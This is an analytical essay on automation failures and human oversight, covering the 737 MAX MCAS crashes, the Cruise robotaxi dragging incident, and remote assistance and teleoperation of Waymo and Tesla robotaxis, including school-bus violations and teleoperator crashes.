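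Accident figures are a poor guide to whether the newer training works. Crews without it had nearly always coped with iced probes, so an airline could improve its training a great deal and see no difference in its accident figures for decades. A better test would put pilots with and without the newer training in a simulator, let them expect a routine flight and then remove the airspeed readings. The failure must surprise them, unlike in the old Air France exercise, where pilots told the investigators that they had expected to need the emergency procedure.

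## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Cruise robotaxi: automatic responses that had to be stopped

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. All 346 people aboard died. In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped and then drove on with her underneath it, because its software had misclassified the collision. Unlike the automation on the Air France and AirAsia flights, which had left the flying to the pilots, these systems kept acting when they needed to be stopped.

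### Why trimming back did not stop MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. During development, Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered this by tilting the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

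The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original version of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. Once the reading fell below a threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position.

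The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they finished trimming, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down again. This makes sense if the sensor works, because a high reading then means that the nose is still too high. If the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the reading stays above the threshold in normal flight, so MCAS tilts the stabiliser nose-down again five seconds after each correction.

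Pilots could also respond to MCAS but trim too briefly to undo it. On Lion Air Flight 610, the first MCAS activation took the trim setting from 6.1 units to 3.8 in ten seconds. The crew then trimmed nose-up for five seconds, which brought it back only to 4.7. At that rate, they would have had to hold the switch for about 13 seconds to undo the activation. A pilot who let go after five seconds each time would lose another 1.4 units per activation.

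The trim switch worked on the MAX, whereas at Nagoya it had done nothing while the autopilots were engaged. Because it worked, the problem may have looked like one that a pilot could manage by trimming.

To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to use two cutout switches on the control stand. These disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor from all trim commands, including the pilots' own. The stabiliser then stays where it is unless the pilots turn a wheel by hand, so trimming the nose back up before using the switches matters a great deal.

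### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. Two crews flew the aircraft with that sensor. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor failed just after take-off. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

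| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| Crew's use of electric trim | Countered several inputs | Countered more than 20 inputs, but the last few only partly | Countered the first input partly and the second fully |
| Cutout switches | Cut out, briefly restored, then cut out until landing | Left in the normal position | Cut out with the aircraft still out of trim; apparently restored shortly before impact |
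| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | All 189 people aboard died | All 157 people aboard died |

On all three flights, the false reading set off warnings before MCAS activated. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side around lift-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

The crew on 28 October trimmed against several nose-down inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost immediately, so he turned the motor off again, and the crew flew to Jakarta trimming by hand. Switching the motor off and on tested whether the automatic trim was responsible. SOHO's operators did not make an equally simple check that could have shown which gyroscope was wrong.

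After landing, the crew reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches, which were the details the next crew most needed. The cockpit recording from the following morning contains no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems.

On Flight 610, the pilots at first had good reason to think their main problem was unreliable airspeed. The first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed, and the captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. When the flaps finished retracting, MCAS trimmed for ten seconds and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the crew had almost two minutes of relief, but they had no way of knowing why, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned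 MCAS.

The crew then retracted the flaps, and MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. They countered it for most of that time, while also talking to controllers and working through a checklist for the airspeed disagreement. They never identified the trim as the fault. When they no longer fully countered the inputs, the aircraft dived into the sea.

### What the surviving crew did differently

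Using the cutout switches was not enough to save the Ethiopian flight, although the switches are the obvious difference between the two Lion Air flights. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches, discussed them and used them after only two MCAS inputs, sooner than the Lion Air crew that landed safely.

When the Ethiopian crew cut out the stabiliser motor, the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down because the captain had undone only part of the first nose-down input. With the motor off, the stabiliser did not move when MCAS commanded a third input, but the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. Aviation Safety Network puts the force at 80 to 110 pounds. The captain asked the first officer to try the manual trim wheel, but the first officer could not turn it.

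About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches. Those inputs could have moved the stabiliser only if somebody had restored power to the motor. That would have been reasonable to try, since the pilots could not trim by hand. But they pressed the switch only very briefly, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The Lion Air captain had also restored the trim power, but he still had enough control to undo what followed.

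Official investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the Ethiopian accident. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators identified the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by the false angle-of-attack reading. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB wanted to add the airline's failure to prepare its crews for uncommanded trim, and both the NTSB and France's BEA commented on the crew's role.

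According to AIN (2022), the NTSB argued that if the crew had first countered the nose-down inputs properly with electric trim, the forces on the column would have stayed controllable even after they cut out the trim motor. It also criticised the Ethiopian draft for not examining what the crew understood about airspeed. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder it is to move the column and the trim wheel when the stabiliser is out of position.

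I think this is probably right about the aircraft, but it is demanding for the crew. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The NTSB summarises that procedure as holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle, using the cutout switches and then trimming by hand. A crew that followed those steps in order, without first trimming electrically, would start trimming by hand with the stabiliser wherever MCAS had left it.

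Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required airlines to give pilots instructions, not formal training. Reading that electric trim can relieve the forces does little to prepare a pilot to use it at the right moment, close to the ground, with the column shaking.

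### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", largely because it expected pilots to deal with it quickly and correctly. FAA guidance allowed this. The NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions, which the three flights tested.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
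| Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it with normal control movements | All three crews countered inputs, but none began the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first one |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian pilots had to pull with up to 110 pounds of force |
| Pilots immediately trim away heavy forces or change the aircraft's configuration | The Ethiopian crew did so only partly; the crew of Flight 610 did so repeatedly, until the last few inputs |
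| Trained crews follow their memorised procedures | One crew cut out the trim and landed, one never did, and one cut it out but apparently restored it |

Boeing tested its classification with pilots in a simulator, but the test made the problem much easier to identify. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Because the engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, the stick shaker did not activate, the airspeed and altitude readings did not disagree, and the pilots had only one problem to explain.

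Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS trimmed for about ten seconds at a time and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch, so it did not look much like a runaway.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers assess all the alerts a fault could cause and that aircraft show pilots more clearly which action comes first. The underlying weakness was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry warned that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

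These findings do not contradict the NTSB's later criticism of the Ethiopian crew. When the NTSB released the recommendations, it pointed out that they concern the assumptions behind the design and do not analyse what the pilots did. A pilot can make a mistake that training would have prevented, and the designer can still have been wrong to rely on nobody making it. The best evidence for this is that even the crew that landed on 28 October responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

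JATR (2019), an international review of the aircraft's certification, favoured removing hazards through design before relying on pilots to manage them. It also noted that MCAS had changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one, and asked whether poor communication had kept people from dealing with the consequences.

### Three limits on the redesigned MCAS

Boeing's redesign makes MCAS compare the two sensors' readings before it activates. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that MCAS cannot operate if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by about 20, 20 and 59 degrees on the three flights, so the new version would have stayed off on all of them.

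The comparison does not show which sensor is wrong, but MCAS can switch off when the two disagree, because it only improves the aircraft's handling in unusual conditions and a pilot can fly without it. The F-16's ground-collision system also goes into standby when its navigation data are poor. The comparison would miss a fault if both sensors went wrong in the same way, which is a real possibility. On Air France 447, ice blocked more than one speed probe at about the same time.

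Boeing added two further limits in case a false reading gets through. MCAS can activate only once in response, so a pilot who trims back no longer has to do it again five seconds later. Boeing also capped how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can always overcome it with the control column. With these limits, the pilots' instinctive response works even if they do not know what MCAS is.

### How the Cruise car classified the collision

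On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Cruise paid for both and supplied the data, but Exponent's conclusions about what the car did after the collision are unflattering enough to Cruise to be credible.

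The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing the road ahead against a pedestrian signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
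| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, and the traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation makes the software begin a stop |
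| 8.8 | The car stops about 20 feet further on |

Analysts disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that it would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, when the pedestrian landed in its lane, and thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that the software had earlier warnings. It had tracked her into the next lane, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possible effects of that collision. The car had also accelerated while she was still crossing in front of it.

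The second movement is much harder to defend. After a collision, the software either kept the car still or moved it out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It located the impact using the object's last position detected by the sensors before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could hardly detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, and the software placed the impact on the side of the car.

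A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the supposed side collision led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car looks for a place to stop at the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. If the car had identified the collision correctly, or if its map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was.

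Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response, because it treated anything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person when choosing what to do. It applied its rule for a person at the side of the car, even though it had the right rule for a person in front.

The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify what they were. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to stop.

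### Could anyone have intervened?

Nobody was in the car, and Cruise's remote staff were in Scottsdale, Arizona. According to Fortune (2024), the car had already begun to pull over by the time the staff received a three-second video of the collision. Koopman says they had a live connection within five seconds of the impact, apparently with a slight delay in picture and sound.

Remote workers could not have prevented the movement, because the car paused for only a twentieth of a second, and they could hardly have shortened it. Exponent assumes that a driver typically takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A remote worker who connected at five seconds and responded in two would have sent a command at seven, more than a second after the car had started to stop by itself. Someone who connected at two seconds might have spared the woman several feet of dragging,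 if they had understood the picture at once and had a command to stop the car.

If the wheels had not slipped, the remote staff would have had a better chance to intervene, because the remaining 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds at 7.7 mph.

It is also unclear how much the staff understood. According to interview notes, one saw the woman on the car's bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman infers from this that they knew about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't establish that, because a person can see a collision and then see the car move without realising that somebody is underneath.

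A safety driver in the car would have felt the impact 1.8 seconds before the car moved again. With a foot near the brake, the driver might have kept the car from moving again or stopped it soon after it did. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and the timing of events in this crash supports that view.

The remote connection was more useful once the car had stopped. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used it to ask the staff in Arizona to keep the car still while they freed the woman. By then the staff only had to stop the car from moving again, and they had minutes to do it.

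### When moving to a safer place causes the harm

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition need not carry the lowest risk available. The car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a state that was supposed to be safer.

Pulling over after a collision can prevent another one and keep the lane clear for ambulances. Cruise had also been severely criticised for cars that got stuck in busy streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. But the software is especially likely to be wrong about the car's surroundings after a collision, because the people and objects that matter most may be too close for the sensors to detect. Koopman therefore recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving, and stay still until the position of everyone nearby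 is clear.

Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same circumstances would stay still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. One crash can't establish the true rate, but it gives some reason to doubt the lower one.

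Even Cruise's own staff were slow to learn what the car had done. An engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Cruise then failed to point out the dragging in its first meetings with state and federal regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

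### What a recovery must know before it deserves deference

MCAS acted on a false measurement. The Cruise software had a camera image of the woman's legs but misinterpreted what had happened. Comparing sensors is a good defence against false measurements, but it would not have been enough in the Cruise case, because the software also had to recognise that the woman it had been tracking, the object it had hit and the legs beside its wheel were the same person.

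A system can check its interpretation of an event against what happens next. If a car has only been struck on the side, it should roll freely when it pulls away. The Cruise car met resistance, which should have counted as evidence that something was underneath it. The software stopped the car only after four seconds of movement, and for a different reason.

The original MCAS did not use the other sensor, which would have given much better evidence that the pilots were right than their nose-up corrections did, even though they made more than 20. Pilots also pull the nose up when an aircraft really is stalling, as Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 showed.

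When the data or the diagnosis is doubtful, the system should take the action that would do the least harm if the system is wrong. For MCAS, that means staying off, and for a car that has just hit something, it usually means staying still. Inaction is not safe in an F-16 diving at the ground, because waiting for certainty would kill the pilot. Pilots can reasonably defer to the F-16's system because it needs comparatively little information to tell whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, mainly the positions of both and the aircraft's path.

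A pilot or remote worker can rarely verify any of this in the seconds available. The captain on 28 October instead tested the automatic trim by switching it off, on and off again, and watching what the aircraft did. This test is safe only while there is enough height and control to undo the result, and the Ethiopian crew did not have enough of either when the trim motor came back on.

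## Robotaxis and their remote staff: giving advice compared with driving

The Cruise crash left the remote staff almost no time to act, but most remote work is slower. A driverless car reaches something its software cannot interpret, such as a half-closed street, and slows or stops until a person elsewhere helps. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the software keeps driving. In teleoperation, the person drives the car.

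Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from an inquiry by the US senator Ed Markey, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises their answers. Of the seven, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars on public roads. The others limit theirs to advice, though Waymo has a narrow exception that it has not yet used in service.

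### From a request to the next move

A driverless vehicle has to stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that an Aurora driverless truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey published this letter with the other companies' replies, of which Motional's explains the steps most clearly.

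Suppose a Motional car reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic signs. The software flags the situation as ambiguous, stops the car and sends a request for help, details of the scene and a proposed plan to the company's centre in Las Vegas. An agent views the feeds from the car's outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. Just before the car moves, the software checks the surroundings again and keeps the car still if something is in the path. If the agent can't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody to it.

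Each request from a Waymo car goes to whichever agent is free and certified to handle that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars, and they return to a common pool after each request. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path leads round an obstacle. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, an answer takes seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before any agent responds. In one example, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it.

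The questions also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6% because the cars can now change lanes around most of these obstacles. This leaves agents with the stranger cases, much as Bainbridge's plant operators were left with the tasks that nobody could automate.

### Advice and direct control

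| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote help | Answering questions and suggesting paths, which the software may reject | Giving advice, changing the path or destination, and nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards |
| Direct control | None in service | Allowed as a last resort, starting from a standstill |
| Top speed under remote commands | 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, in training only | 2 mph, or 10 mph if the software grants access |
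| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |

Waymo's exception covers a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road and needs to move fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States could prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph. In February 2026, Waymo wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training.

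The exception exists because advice can't help when the software finds no path that it classifies as safe. It will reject every suggestion, and the car will stay in the way. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an Austin police officer who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. Tesla defends direct control on the grounds that a teleoperator can move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency workers or the company's field staff.

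Advice has an advantage over remote driving when the person makes a mistake, because the software can reject it. Suppose an agent suggests a blocked path once in 100 times, and the software misses such an obstacle once in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 suggestions. A teleoperator who makes the same mistake hits the obstacle unless the software can intervene. But the errors are often not independent, because the software usually sends a request when it has trouble interpreting the scene. It can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it could not resolve.

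### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

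Every company in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry had given assurances that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office rightly argues that this incident casts doubt on those assurances. The software could check that nobody was in front of the car, but a child might step out a moment later. It could allow for that danger only if it could tell whether the signals were active, and it had sent the question to find that out.

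The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. Markey's office suggested that the agent might not have held a US driving licence or might have seen a delayed image. The licence explanation seems unlikely, since the agent worked in Michigan and most American drivers know what flashing red lights on a school bus look like. A delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference when a bus has been standing with its stop arms out. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have taken the four cars driving past as a sign that the signals were off.

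Designers could require more than one answer before a car acts on a "No" to this kind of question. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

That is far too high for driving past children. A second "No" would reduce it to about 0.2%, unless the same problem, such as a bad camera angle, misled both agents. A "Yes" would need no second opinion, because a mistaken "Yes" would cause only a short wait.

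### The software's own mistakes with school buses

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, and the software could do so without an agent's help. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was impeding the bus and drive on to clear the way, overriding the rule that protected the children.

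Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025 and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January, Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's had recorded nine. Both districts asked Waymo to stop offering rides while pupils were travelling to and from school. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that Waymo refused Austin's request, and asks who should decide when a fleet must suspend service after repeated violations.

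Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, but Koopman roughly estimates that their record of violations is perhaps ten times worse. Both could be right if Waymo means harm, since none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. Human drivers are also a poor standard, since a 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated that they pass school buses illegally 39.3 million times a year.

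In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the number of citations depends on how violations are detected. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while Koopman notes that Atlanta's reports rely on people noticing a violation.

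The agent's error on 12 January therefore does not show that the car would be safer without remote staff. The software stopped correctly that morning, and the agent's wrong answer led the car to start moving again. But the software also moved off on other mornings without being told to, and a correct answer from a person might have kept the car still.

Eleven days later, another Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car had been travelling at 17 mph. It braked before the impact and stopped in its lane almost immediately afterwards. The child, who had minor injuries, got up and walked to the kerb. An agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

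This order of events is much safer than the one in the Cruise crash because the car moved only after the child was clear and a person had told it to. Waymo's cars may not always wait for a person, since Waymo, in its reply to Markey, describes software that pulls over after detecting a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it.

### Five crashes under Tesla's remote control

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a teleoperator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the three up to May, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds the two from August.

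| Date and place | Why a person took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The software would not move the car forward | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
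| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Not given; the car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

The three crashes from May 2026 onwards caused only property damage. In the two earlier ones, the car carried a safety monitor but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

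The two earlier crashes could have been much more serious than the three later ones. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car moving at 9 mph has about 20 times the energy it has at 2 mph and 81 times the energy it has at 1 mph. A person standing behind the barricade could have been badly hurt. The three later crashes all happened at or below the 2 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey in March 2026. This is consistent with stricter use of the limit, but three crashes are too few to establish it.

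Tesla's other safeguards include checking the connection and the health of the car's systems before a teleoperator can move it. These checks do not prevent a collision with a dumpster at walking pace. In the Houston crash, a driver in the car might also have failed to see the stump. But a gap of a few centimetres is harder to judge through cameras, when the operator cannot feel the car move or lean out of the window.

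A teleoperator, like a driver who has just looked up from another task, joins late and hasn't seen how the car got into difficulty. Tesla's requirement that the car be stationary gives the teleoperator time to study the scene before moving, but doesn't ensure that they do.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in Tesla's reports up to September 2026. Five happened under remote control, the same number as in earlier filings. Tesla did not mark the driver as remote in two of those five reports, so only the written descriptions reveal it. Tesla recorded its automated driving system as engaged in all five, so anyone who relied on that field would blame the software for a person's driving. Tesla also withheld the descriptions from the public until May 2026.

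### Why five crashes do not give a rate

Companies do not file crash reports for remote interventions that go well, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in the reports ended in a collision does not show how often teleoperators crash. Calculating that rate would require the total number of times they drove, which Tesla has not disclosed. Five crashes in 100 interventions would be a rate of 5%, which would be alarming for work at walking pace, while five in 10,000 would be 0.05%.

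Even a correct rate would be easy to misread, because teleoperators get the hardest cases. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 tight spots. The software handles 9,900 and hits something in ten, or about 0.1%. It stops at the other 100, where teleoperators take over and hit something in five. Their rate is 5%, about 50 times as high. But if the software had tried those 100 itself, it might have hit something in 15, in which case the teleoperators prevented ten collisions.

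The same difficulty affects any comparison with Waymo. Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021, but neither company lets remote staff drive, so that record is not evidence that advice works better. A fair comparison would follow what happened to each stuck car, including collisions after bad advice, blocked ambulances and people the company sent onto a busy road to fetch a car.

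### How far a car moves before a command arrives

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and each command then takes time to reach the car. The car's speed multiplied by the total delay gives the distance it travels in that time. At 10 mph (4.47 metres per second), the car covers a noticeable part of a parking manoeuvre during even a short delay.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 2 mph | Distance at 10 mph |
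|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 seconds | Shortest average one-way delay in Markey's inquiry | 9 cm | 45 cm |
| 0.30 seconds | Delay that can make remote driving dangerous, according to research that Markey's office cites | 27 cm | 1.3 m |
| 0.38 seconds | Motional's delay from car to agent (0.30) plus the delay back (0.08) | 34 cm | 1.7 m |
| 0.50 seconds | May Mobility's worst case | 45 cm | 2.2 m |

Motional and May Mobility do not drive cars remotely, so their figures only indicate how such a connection would affect a company that did. Tesla gave Markey no figure.

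The teleoperator usually adds more delay than the network. If an object appears in front of a car moving at 10 mph, the car travels 1.7 metres during a two-way network delay of 0.38 seconds and another 4.5 metres if the teleoperator takes one second to react. Hard braking adds 1.2 metres, for a total of 7.4 metres. At 2 mph the total is about 1.3 metres. A low speed limit therefore protects people more than a faster connection would.

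Delay matters less for advice than for driving, because the software does its own braking and checks the path again before moving. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 0.15 seconds from its US centres and 0.25 seconds from the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey's office treats the difference as a risk of using overseas staff. An extra tenth of a second would be a poor reason to forbid those staff to answer questions about a stopped car, but a better one to forbid them to drive it. Delay could still mislead an agent giving advice if a traffic signal changed just after the camera captured it. Neither research nor a federal standard has established how much delay is safe for advice.

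### Hundreds of requests at once

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of the robotaxis stalled and that they blocked emergency vehicles.

A company can run a large fleet with few agents because its cars normally need help at different times. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 20 seconds, the agents would be busy about a quarter of the time. In a blackout, the requests are no longer spread out, because many cars reach dark traffic lights at once.

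The effect can be large even if every agent works quickly. Suppose 600 cars are driving in the dark area, each reaches a traffic light after a minute of driving, and the software requests confirmation every time. At 20 seconds per answer, 70 agents can handle 210 requests a minute. Without a queue, the cars would send 450 a minute, so a queue builds up. It grows until only 210 cars are moving and 390 are standing still, because the moving cars then send only as many requests as the agents can handle. Each request then waits about a minute and a half before an agent looks at it.

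If the software requested confirmation at only one light in four, the same cars would send about 140 requests a minute, and the 70 agents could keep up. The fleet would look well staffed until requests exceeded the agents' capacity, and then hundreds of cars would stop. These numbers are illustrative, and the real agents would also have had other cities to serve. But the example shows why a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that a fleet can handle a blackout.

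Hiring enough agents for the worst day would leave most of them idle on other days. Software that can treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop without confirmation would reduce the queue more cheaply, but more decisions would go unchecked. It would also need to follow directions from the police officers who often direct traffic in an outage. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued another recall in November 2026, partly because its cars handled manually controlled junctions badly.

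California had banned Waymo from its freeways earlier that month. In one of the incidents behind the ban, police were weaving a patrol car across the lanes to slow traffic, and a Waymo tried to drive past. Remote assistance that begins with a request from the car is no help if the software does not detect anything unusual.

### How many cars can one person watch?

A person watching the cars continuously might catch problems that the software misses. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes an experiment at Coventry University on how many cars one person can supervise. Twenty-four people each monitored fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars, for 15 minutes per fleet. Each car appeared as a video on a large screen, with a message explaining why it had stopped and a timer showing for how long. The participants had to spot stuck cars and pass them to another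 operator, but did not drive or give advice themselves.

The researchers published the results on fleet size separately and focused here on what made people step in. The border of a car's video normally turned amber once the car had been stationary for ten seconds, but the researchers left out this alert for one car at the end of each trial. They expected people to overlook more stuck cars without it, but people stepped in more often, whether or not the car needed help.

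The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83 across the different events. More than half of the needless interventions were for cars picking up or dropping off passengers, stops that lasted 45 seconds on average. The participants could not see inside the car, and some began to doubt that the stop was deliberate. Bogg and Birrell attribute the interventions partly to a bias towards action, since stepping in feels more responsible than waiting.

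The amber border seems to have reassured people that the software had registered the stop. But it also made them less likely to help cars that were stuck, so it did not simply improve their judgement. Only the last event lacked the alert, so tiredness or impatience near the end of a trial may explain part of the difference.

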